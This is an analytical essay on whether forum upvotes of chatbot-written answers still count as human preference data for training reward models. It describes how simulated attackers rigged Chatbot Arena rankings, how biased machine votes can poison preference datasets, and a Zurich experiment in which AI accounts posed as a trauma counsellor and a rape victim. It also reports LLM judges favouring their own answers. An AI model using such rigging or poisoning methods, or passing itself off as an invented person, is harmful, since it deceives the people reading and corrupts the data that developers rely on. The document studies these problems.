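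A more recent experiment on Reddit suggests a limit to this kind of influence. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave fairly inexperienced users awards, which appear as badges below a post or comment. Some awards came from an account that looked human and others from an obvious bot. Recipients didn't go on to write more than users who got no award, and their later posts and comments didn't attract more votes or replies. However, the experiment tested awards rather than votes, and it tracked recipients' later activity, not the final score of the comment that got the badge. An early boost may help the comment that receives it without helping the same person's other comments.

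Many vote totals in preference datasets are low, so small differences in votes have a large effect. Under Askell and colleagues' rule, two answers with one vote each have the same score and can't form a pair. One extra vote raises one answer's score from 1 to 2, and the dataset can then include a preference that no reader held.

### What it costs to shift a public ranking

Two studies of Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on pairs of chatbot answers, estimated how many votes it takes to change a result. Developers value ranking high on the site, and some use its votes as preference data. Both studies ran their attacks on copies of about 1.7 million past votes, so neither affected the real ranking.

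In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a team from Google and several universities first showed that an attacker could usually tell which chatbot had written an answer, with more than 95 percent accuracy, even though the site hides the names. The simulated attacker then voted only when the chosen chatbot appeared. Because the site picks chatbots at random, this meant requesting many more comparisons than the attacker voted on:

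| Change in rank | Votes needed | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The chatbot in fifth place already had 47,703 votes, and new votes equal to less than 1 percent of that total moved it up a place. Pushing the third-placed chatbot down to fourth was harder and took 3,125 votes.

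*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to waste fewer comparisons. The site calculates its ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which fits the scores of all the chatbots to all the votes at once. A vote can therefore change chatbot A's rank even when A isn't in the comparison. For example, if B loses to C, B's score falls, and A's earlier victories over B count for less. By using every comparison, the simulated attacker could raise a chatbot's rank with only hundreds of votes. Min and colleagues count each comparison as a vote, so their figure should be compared with the right-hand column of the table, where the smallest number is 18,000.

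Without any defences, the Google team's attack would have cost about $440, nearly all of it for the program that recognizes the chosen chatbot. Chatbot Arena did have defences, including bot protection and limits on use, and it told the team that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate its ranking. The researchers worked with the site to add more, such as requiring visitors to log in. They note that a login could change how ordinary people use the site, so it may also slightly change the votes.

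According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, an attacker would pay about $2.20 per comparison if the site refused to count repeated prompts. Moving from fifth place to fourth would then cost nearly $40,000 instead of $440. Forums can't copy this defence, because their voters don't write prompts. The researchers also tested a statistical check for users whose votes differ from everyone else's. It caught careless attackers but missed those who imitated ordinary voters. Even with every defence in place, the researchers thought it almost impossible to stop a rich attacker who hired enough real people to vote.

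A single forum thread is a much easier target than this ranking. Forums show who wrote each answer, so an attacker doesn't have to work that out, and a few dozen votes can outweigh everyone else's. But each thread supplies only a few of the millions of pairs in a large dataset. Someone who wanted to change how a reward model scores answers in general would have to manipulate many threads, while a marketer would need only the handful that discuss one product.

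## Is a human vote on a machine-written answer still human preference data?

A sincere upvote on a chatbot's answer still records what a person liked. Much commissioned preference data, including HH-RLHF, already consists of people's choices between machine-written responses. Developers use reward models to score machine-written responses, so votes on chatbots' answers may be better training data for them than votes on older answers written by programmers.

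But forum readers normally assume that a person wrote the answer, whereas paid annotators generally know that a model did. A reader may upvote advice on repairing a boiler because the writer seems to have fixed the same one. If a chatbot made up that experience, the reader's preference is genuine but rests on a false belief. Voters can also choose only among the answers posted, so if a few models write more and more of them, the votes will be less informative about what else people might have liked.

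How much this matters depends on how many pairs include a machine-written answer, and on whether readers vote differently on such answers.

### How many pairs are affected

The earlier estimate that about 4 percent of Reddit pairs include a machine-written comment comes from a general formula. If language models wrote a share s of the answers, scattered at random, then:

share of pairs with a machine-written answer = 1 − (1 − s)²

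| Machine-written answers | Pairs with at least one | Pairs with exactly one | Pairs with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 3.9% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 15% | 28% | 25.5% | 2.25% |
| 20% | 36% | 32% | 4% |

If machine-written answers cluster in certain threads, they reach fewer pairs, though never a smaller share than s itself.

At these levels, nearly all the affected pairs set a machine-written answer against a human one. Datasets like HH-RLHF are a poor precedent because they compare machine text with machine text. The chatbot's style can decide the result in a mixed pair, but not when both answers share it. If machine-written answers win more than half the time, a reward model can reduce its loss by favouring whatever sets their style apart, even if readers upvoted them for some other reason.

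### Do readers prefer machine-written answers?

La Cava and colleagues compared the net votes on comments that their detector flagged as machine-written with those on other comments from the same subreddit and month. They did this for the 102 combinations of subreddit and month that had at least 50 comments of each kind. For each combination, they drew 1,000 random samples of unflagged comments, each as large as the flagged group, and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant in more than half the samples.

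Twenty-six combinations passed this test, and the machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of them. The split would have been more even by chance. The other 76 combinations showed no reliable difference, although some groups were too small for the test to detect a modest one.

Ten of the significant results came from r/relationship_advice, more than from any other subreddit. The average effect there was a Cliff's delta of 0.28. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random machine-written comment outscores a random human one, minus the chance of the reverse. Ignoring ties, the machine-written comment would outscore the human one about 64 percent of the time, which is a large enough advantage for a reward model to learn from.

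Readers may not have been responding to the machine's style. Seven of the significant results came from r/teenagers, where the detector seems unreliable. The researchers matched comments only by subreddit and month, and did not control for topic or the author's popularity. In the support and advice communities, flagged comments averaged 339 words and human ones 265. The longer story usually won on r/WritingPrompts too, so length may explain part of the advantage.

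In those same communities, human comments also drew more parallels with the writer's own life, while machine-written ones offered more appreciation and comfort. If readers upvoted comments for being comforting, a reward model trained on these pairs would learn to favour comforting answers over answers drawn from personal experience. La Cava and colleagues did not test whether readers voted for that reason.

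Two studies of programming answers reached opposite results. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), 30 developers each compared ten pairs of answers without knowing which came from ChatGPT and which from Stack Overflow. They preferred ChatGPT's in 203 of 300 ratings, or 68 percent. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), participants preferred the human answers overall. The researchers found errors in more than half of ChatGPT's answers, and participants occasionally chose a wrong one because it was articulate and confident in tone.

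Both studies are out of date, since current models make far fewer programming mistakes than ChatGPT did in 2023, so voters have fewer wrong answers to upvote. But the remaining mistakes are probably harder to notice, and a reader who can't spot an error can still judge the answer only by its style.

### The r/changemyview experiment

The best-known test of how people respond to undisclosed machine text took place on r/changemyview, a subreddit with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Awarding a delta is a more demanding judgement than upvoting, because the poster has to admit that the reply persuaded them.

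Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on the subreddit from November 2024 to March 2025. According to their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), language models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model picked one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the chosen reply for harmful content before an account posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

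The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalized replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

| Source of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% |
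| Generic | 16.8% |
| Model trained on past deltas | 9.0% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% |

The human figure is easy to beat because it includes every careless reply. But the personalized replies also did better than about 99 percent of regular commenters. The accounts collected more than 10,000 karma, Reddit's vote-based reputation score, and the researchers report that no user said they suspected AI had written the comments.

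The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of only 7.7 percent. The two sources probably count different things. The accounts had commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 because they excluded posts that had since disappeared. The Decoder's total may also include follow-up replies in the same threads.

These comments would have looked excellent in a preference dataset, since they averaged more than five points of karma each and SHP requires a score of only 2. OpenAI has tested its models' persuasiveness on data from r/changemyview, where they were posted, and has an agreement to train on Reddit's content, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

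The accounts also used invented identities, including, according to the moderators, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Some posters may therefore have changed their minds because of fabricated personal testimony.

A reward model is given only the text, so it would learn that readers like "as a trauma counsellor" just as easily from a real counsellor's comment as from an invented one's. Developers already have to deal with this, since a chatbot can't truthfully say it. The harm from an invented counsellor is that votes reveal less about the advice. When a real counsellor describes what helped her patients, readers have some reason to think the advice works, and their upvotes reflect that. When the counsellor is invented, an upvote shows only that the story was convincing.

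Some machine-written comments don't have this problem. For example, someone may describe a real experience to a chatbot and ask it to improve the English. A detector might flag the result, but the comment doesn't mislead readers about anything that matters to the advice.

The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people without asking, even though the subreddit regularly helps researchers who approach it first. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had seen. The researchers apologized for breaking the rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

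The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand, Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post. After the complaint, the university formally warned the lead researcher but said the risks were minimal and blocking publication would be disproportionate. The researchers then chose not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, condemned the project on moral and legal grounds, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Reddit also issued formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

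Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, questioned whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could do its job if they didn't. A delta is informative as preference data because the poster took the argument seriously. Someone who suspects that half the replies are automated has less reason to read them carefully, or to post at all.

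### Does training on machine text ruin a model?

The damage from honest votes on machine-written answers looks modest so far, but it could build up. People post a model's answers, readers vote on them, developers train the next model on the result, and people then post that model's answers.

The best-known worry about such loops is model collapse, which doesn't involve votes. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a process in which each generation of models degrades because it learns from the previous one's output. Rare content disappears first. If one answer in a million mentions an unusual remedy, a sample of 100,000 answers will probably miss it, and a model trained on that sample can't recover it. In the late stage, the output varies little and hardly resembles the original data.

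Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models predicted the original text less well and produced some sentences that the first model would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

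Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, reply that nobody throws away the old data. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories in two ways. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the error on test stories rose. When the new stories joined the old ones, it stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so people had written none of the data in either case.)

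They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, generation i adds error in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded.

Other researchers are less reassured. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data doesn't generally solve the problem unless the machine-written share shrinks toward zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation protects well-behaved models but that some models still collapse severely. Researchers disagree partly over what "model collapse" means. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some count any loss compared with real data as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit.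 Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid the catastrophic versions, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat.

Forums keep old posts as new ones are added, so catastrophic model collapse is unlikely here. Losing rare answers is a bigger concern for preference data, because readers can't upvote an unusual answer if nobody posts it.

### Training on the answers people choose

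Votes change the process because the answers people select are no longer a random sample. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the effect of this selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their main example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. The user picks one to enlarge, and the dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures.

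In their model, each round has three steps:

- The current model generates K outputs.
- A person picks one, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula extended to K options.
- The next model learns to imitate the picks.

When K is 2, the effect on any particular output x is easy to write down:

new share of x = old share of x × 2 × (chance that x beats a random output of the same model)

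An output that wins more than half its comparisons becomes more common, and one that wins fewer becomes rarer. Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer equally often, and people prefer kind A to kind B by one point of reward, so that A wins 73 percent of their comparisons. Against a random answer, which is A itself half the time, A wins about 62 percent. Its share therefore rises from 50 to 62 percent in the first round. It rises faster when people choose from more options:

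| Round | Share of A, choosing from two | Share of A, choosing from very many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% |
| 2 | 72% | 88% |
| 3 | 82% | 95% |
| 4 | 89% | 98% |
| 5 | 93% | 99% |

Ferbach and colleagues proved that when people choose from very many options, t rounds of choosing and imitating have the same effect as RLHF with a drift penalty of strength 1/t. Each additional round is like weakening that penalty. This result is the best argument for treating votes on machine text as human preference data, because people's choices alone are enough to steer the models toward what they like, even though nobody trains a reward model or records which outputs lost.

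The same mathematics also implies a loss of variety. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward, measured as e^r, rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so it stops rising only when all the outputs have the same reward. Outputs that tie for the highest reward survive in their original proportions, so the model needn't end up repeating a single answer. But exact ties are rare, and the effect of small preferences compounds over many rounds. If people choose A over B just 52.5 percent of the time, a large minority may prefer B, yet with very many options, 50 rounds make A about 148 times as common as B, starting from equal shares.

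Mixing in real data limits the loss. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average reward ends up higher than at the start and the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data. Their guarantee holds if the selected machine output makes up less than 1/K of the training mix, where K is the number of options people choose from. That is under half for two options and under a quarter for four.

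The experiments used small photographs from ten classes, with an image classifier in place of people. When the classifier rewarded planes, the model soon produced almost only planes. When it rewarded any picture it could classify confidently, some classes still crowded out others, even though class was not part of the rule. When two-thirds of the training images were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly even and the reward still improved.

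Unlike this model, a forum has voters with different tastes, and most Reddit comments still come from people, which keeps new data well inside the safe range. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the theory to people with different tastes and again relies on reference data to keep the process stable.

### When tastes change or voters are hostile

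People's preferences may also shift toward what AI models produce. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that preferences move a little toward the AI's average output in every round. In their model, without real data, an output with a big enough early lead wins permanently, because the AI produces more of it and people come to like it more. If this happened on forums, votes would partly measure what readers had got used to.

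In their experiment, simulated users who began by preferring planes ended up with over 95 percent planes after 20 rounds, and the same happened with cats. Selection alone probably caused most of this shift, because preferences moved only 1 percent of the way in each round, or at most 18 percent over the whole run. The result therefore isn't strong evidence about changing tastes.

Their remedy, adding real photographs, is more useful. When 90 percent of the mix was real, the classes stayed nearly even regardless of which class users had first preferred. When the researchers chose the real photographs carefully, selected machine output could make up 67 percent of the mix while each of four protected classes stayed above 8 percent. A developer could try the same with forum data by seeking out the kinds of human answers that chatbots rarely write.

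Forums also mix the output of several models, and voters in different communities want different things. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that learn from each other's output. In one simulation, increasing human selection for the first model improved both models when they influenced each other weakly. When they influenced each other strongly, increasing selection still improved the first model but made the second worse at satisfying its own users. The simulation shows that selection can backfire, but it used simple statistical models, so it doesn't establish that this happens on Reddit.

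All of this assumes that people choose honestly. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, added hostile voters, whom a company might recruit to spoil a competitor's model. If the hostile voters' taste is positively correlated with everyone else's, the model still moves toward what ordinary users like. A marketer who upvotes clear, helpful answers that happen to mention his product might do little harm in this sense. If the correlation is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed.

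Wei and Zhang reversed 20 percent of the preference labels in an image experiment. When they reversed labels at random, the results varied from run to run, but in the main example the model still produced a reasonable share of the classes that users liked most. When an algorithm chose which labels to reverse, the model produced mostly the classes that users liked least. An attacker would find it hard to reverse a fifth of all pairs on a site the size of Reddit, and would also need good data on what users prefer.

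Real data pulled the mix of classes back toward that of the original photographs, not toward what users preferred, so it didn't solve this problem. Human-written answers can keep a dataset varied, but they can't correct votes that misstate what people like.

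## What do machine votes do to a reward model?

A machine vote misrepresents what people like only when people would have voted differently. The damage to a reward model therefore depends on the share of votes that machines cast and on how much their choices differ from people's. Reward models can tolerate a surprising number of random errors, but errors in a consistent direction do much more harm, and AI judges have fairly consistent preferences.

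### Mixing machine votes with human ones

Suppose each vote is a choice between answers A and B. People prefer A with probability h, machines prefer A with probability m, and machines cast a share q of the votes. The share of votes that A gets is then:

p = (1 − q)h + qm

A reward model that fits this share exactly gives A a score lead of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula solved for the difference between the scores. If 60 percent of people prefer A and no machines vote, the lead is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. The table shows how the lead changes as machines add votes.

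| Machine share of votes | Machines toss a coin (m = 0.5) | Machines favour B nine times in ten (m = 0.1) | Machines favour A nine times in ten (m = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.28 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

Random machine votes shrink A's lead but never reverse it, because p stays above one half as long as people cast any of the votes. If machines favour B and cast a tenth of all votes, the lead falls from 0.41 to 0.20. At a fifth the lead is gone, and beyond that the reward model scores B above A even though people prefer A. Machine votes that agree with the majority also do some harm, because they make a mild preference look strong.

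The preference reverses when machines cast (h − 0.5) / (h − m) of the votes, so the threshold depends heavily on how divided people are. With m at 0.1, machines must cast half the votes to overturn a preference that 90 percent of people share, but less than 5 percent to overturn one that 52 percent share.

Machine votes have a small effect at the levels that seem likely on Reddit as a whole. If Reddit missed about as many fake votes as it revokes, they would make up at most about 3 percent of the total. Even if all of them leaned heavily toward B, A's lead would still be 0.34. But the share of fake votes could be far higher in threads that recommend products.

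Unlike in this model, voters on real forums rarely compare two answers directly, and most recipes keep only the winner of each pair. When answers have many votes, keeping only the winner makes the effect of machine votes more abrupt. Random votes change few labels because A still wins nearly every time. Votes that lean toward B also change few labels until the machine share passes the reversal point, after which they change most of them.

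### Which way machine votes lean

The best evidence on m comes from experiments in which language models choose between texts. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, paired human-written descriptions of products, research papers and films with descriptions of the same items by language models. They then asked five models which item they would recommend, showing each pair in both orders. A small group of people judged some of the same pairs without knowing who had written what. These are the results for descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-4:

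| Item | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Research papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

If A is the human-written product description, then h is about 0.64 and m is 0.11, which is close to the worst case in the example above. People's preference would be reversed once machine votes passed 26 percent of the total. For papers and films, people also leaned toward GPT-4's version, so machine votes would only exaggerate that preference.

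The human figures are rough. Only 13 people took part, with six judging each kind of item, and they could say they had no preference, so the true h for products may be lower than 0.64. The models are also old.

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, asks whether the models were responding to signs of AI authorship or to something else in the text. The distinction matters more for concerns about discrimination against human writers than for a reward model, which is trained on the votes either way.

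#### Do models prefer their own answers?

A model might also vote for its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 favoured their own news summaries, most strongly when the alternative came from a person. When the researchers trained models to get better or worse at recognizing their own summaries, this self-preference rose or fell accordingly.

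A strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of stronger models' self-preference was justified in this way. The unjustified part persisted mainly on questions the judge had itself answered incorrectly.

Even that part may be mostly guessing. A judge that can't solve a problem may pick a wrong answer more or less at random, and sometimes that answer will be its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only 51 percent of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant after this comparison.

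Recent models still show some self-preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges placed the same answer. All eight models favored their own answers, by between 0.32 places for the smaller of Alibaba's two Qwen models and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing rankings of the same answer keeps a model from looking biased just because it writes well.

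Showing the judges the authors' names reduced the bias slightly, so it doesn't seem to come from favoring a name. Ansari and colleagues suggest that models respond to familiar style or habits of reasoning. Predictable wording doesn't fully explain the bias, though. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts that a judge found about equally predictable and still found self-preference, clearly on a coding test and barely on a medical one. The bias was stronger for texts that the judge recognized as its own.

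A taste that all models share is probably a bigger problem for forum votes than self-preference is. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed Laurito and colleagues' data to separate the two. The models chose their own descriptions over human ones only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general tastes predicted, a difference that could easily be chance. A 5-point difference would almost certainly have shown up in the data. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time. Żatuchin has a stake in the answer because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the calculation uses the original team's public counts.

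These findings are compatible with those of Ansari and colleagues, because Ansari's judges compared machine-written answers only with one another. Pairs on Reddit more typically contain one human-written and one machine-written answer, and votes from almost any model on such pairs would tend to push the reward model in the same direction.

#### Length and position

AI judges also rate long answers more highly. In Ansari and colleagues' test, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight, after controlling for which model wrote it. The longer answers may have been better, since they can be more complete, and the doctors' review that would check this is unfinished. But Ansari and colleagues cite another experiment in which some AI judges gave long answers high scores even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions.

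The order of the answers sways many AI judges. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25 percent of comparisons and Llama 2 in 89 percent. In a laboratory, researchers can show each pair in both orders and average the results. But a forum usually shows the highest-scoring answer first, so a model that favours the first answer would keep adding votes to the leading one, much as an early upvote sways human readers. A model can also favour the second answer. In one set of Żatuchin's data, GPT-3.5 chose the second text nine times in ten.

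### Twenty votes that amount to one

The mixture formula gives the average result but does not account for correlation among the machine votes. Accounts that run the same model may all repeat one judgement, as may voters who copy the same chatbot.

Suppose 81 people and 20 machines vote on A and B, and each person prefers A with probability 0.6. If each machine votes at random, independently of the others, A wins a majority about 95 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the machines all run one model, which favours A and B equally often across the whole dataset but always votes the same way on a given pair. All 20 machine votes then go to the same option, and A wins only about 67 percent of the time. Machines cast about a fifth of the votes in both cases, and m is 0.5 on average, but the share of wrong labels rises from about 5 percent to about 33 percent.

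Statisticians express this as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of votes and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Twenty votes with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.9 independent votes. Adding more accounts barely increases this, since even a million such votes carry no more information than two independent ones. A dataset builder who requires the winner to have twice the loser's score, as the Stanford team suggested for SHP, is relying on large margins to indicate real agreement, but a block of identical votes can produce such a margin without real agreement.

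Using several models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to have similar preferences. Treating their choices as independent can also mislead researchers. When Żatuchin analysed the 21,828 choices in Laurito and colleagues' data individually, the models' preference for their own writing looked highly significant. But results for each combination of writer and judge varied about four times as much as they would have if the choices were independent. When Żatuchin treated each combination as a single observation, the evidence for the preference disappeared.

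### Training on damaged labels

Several teams have trained models on preference data that they damaged on purpose. *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes the closest experiment to coin-tossing voters. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the labels with random ones, trained reward models on the result, and tested them on RewardBench:

| Labels replaced at random | Accuracy on RewardBench |
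|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

Replacing half of the labels lowered accuracy by less than nine points. The errors have no pattern, so they largely cancel out over many pairs and the real preference remains. Accuracy barely fell on safety questions but fell more on reasoning and the harder chat questions.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the preferred and rejected answers instead. Swapping 10 percent of labels does as much damage as assigning 20 percent at random, because half of all random labels happen to be right. Wu trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the 160,800 pairs of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and tested them on clean pairs.

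Swapping 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, which a developer would probably not notice. The average score difference between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved in the smaller model when Wu swapped about 16 percent of the labels, and in the larger one at about 33 percent. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts halving at about 25 percent when preferences are weak and earlier when they are strong, so these results are roughly as expected.

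A smaller score difference isn't necessarily a serious problem, because best-of-N sampling uses only the ranking of the answers, and in RLHF a developer can partly compensate by weakening the penalty for drift. Changes in the ranking are more worrying. With 10 percent of labels swapped, the smaller model changed which answer it scored higher on 11 percent of the test pairs, though some of these changes were corrections.

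Wu also used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with an undamaged reward model. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of swapped labels rose. It vanished at 50 percent, as it had to, because swapping half the labels leaves no information. But even the reward model trained on those labels gave its chosen answers higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working.

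In the experiment most relevant to machine votes, the damage depended on which labels were wrong. Wu swapped 30 percent of labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest score differences or those with the smallest. Swapping the clear-cut pairs left most of the signal intact, but swapping the close ones nearly destroyed it and reversed 40 percent of the smaller model's verdicts, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random. By the mixture formula, votes that lean one way overturn these close pairs first. The experiment covers only small models and one dataset, but it suggests that the reassuring results for random errors don't carry over to machine votes.

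#### How a lean becomes a habit

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) call features "shortcuts" when they help a reward model predict the labels but are not what people cared about. Their examples include length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever the user says. If the preferred answers in the training data mostly agree with the user, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding agreement, and will then misjudge cases where the better answer disagrees.

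If machine voters favor a style, a reward model can learn that style as a shortcut even when people have no preference for it. Suppose people are evenly split between two versions of an answer, but machines choose the one in a chatbot's style 89 percent of the time, as they did for product descriptions. If machines cast a tenth of the votes, the chatbot-style version wins 53.9 percent of the total, a lead of 0.16 in log-odds.

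Training amplifies this small lead. In theory, RLHF multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e raised to the power of the score lead divided by the strength of the drift penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, a lead of 0.16 multiplies the odds of the chatbot's style over the alternative by almost five, even though people had no preference between them. Collecting more votes of the same kind would only make the reward model's estimate of that lead more precise.

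### Correcting for wrong labels

A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can adjust the training loss. The best-known method is robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss as before, but an answer's score depends on how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began.

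*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the correction. Write ε for the probability that a label is wrong. Then:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier example, A leads by one point, so the loss is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B. Suppose the true label is A and 10 percent of labels are wrong. The ordinary loss then averages 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 1.31, or 0.41, when it would be 0.31 with no wrong labels. The corrected loss is 0.19 for a label that favours A and 1.44 for one that favours B. These average 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1.44, or 0.31, so the correction recovers the right average without identifying which labels are wrong.

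The correction works only if the error rate ε is known and the same for every pair. If ε is 0.5, the labels are pure noise and the formula divides by zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real error rates between 5 and 20 percent, but a developer who guesses wrongly within that range will correct too much or too little.

The correction fails when machine votes lean one way. It estimates people's true preference for A as (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε), where p is the observed share of votes for A. Suppose the true preference is 0.60. If machines cast 20 percent of votes at random, p is 0.58, and correcting with an ε of 0.1 recovers 0.60. If those machines instead vote for B nine times in ten, p is 0.50, and the estimate stays at 0.50 for any ε below 0.5. If their share rises to 30 percent, p falls to 0.45, and correcting with an ε of 0.15 lowers the estimate to 0.43, further from the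 truth, because the formula moves estimates away from 0.50 and so can't restore a majority that machine votes have reversed.

Newer methods drop the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of an error depend on the content of the pair. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates that chance for each pair during training. When 20 percent of the labels were swapped, it gave the swapped pairs an average error probability of 0.47 and the others 0.20. It distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.73, which is useful but far from reliable.

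Methods like this look for labels that conflict with what the model has learned from the rest of the data, so randomly swapped labels stand out. But if machine votes consistently favour one style, the model learns to favour it too, and human votes against that style start to look like mistakes.

A developer could undo the lean exactly by computing (p − qm) / (1 − q), but this requires both m and q for each pair. The developer might be able to estimate m by asking the popular models to judge the pair, but would still need to know how many of the votes those models cast to find q.

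### Would machine votes be an improvement?

People's labels are not very reliable. Wu asked 50 paid participants to choose between pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. Sometimes Wu showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it, and they failed to notice in 91 percent of those cases. They also agreed with HH-RLHF's existing labels only 56 percent of the time. If many human votes are this unstable, consistent machine votes might improve the data.

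Several experiments support this. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that a model disputed, 25 percent of them in HH-RLHF and 20 percent in a dataset of summaries. Language models trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals. Similarly, Liu and colleagues at Skywork reversed the labels on some pairs they had discarded and added those pairs back. Their best reward model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

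Afzali and colleagues went further and replaced most of the human annotators with language models of at most half a billion parameters. They trained each small model on 30 percent of the human labels and had it label the rest. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO then scored 74.8 on average, against 73.7 with human labels. Giving more weight to the small model's confident labels raised the score to 75.6. A plausible reason is that a model trained on thousands of people's choices predicts the typical choice and leaves out individual mistakes.

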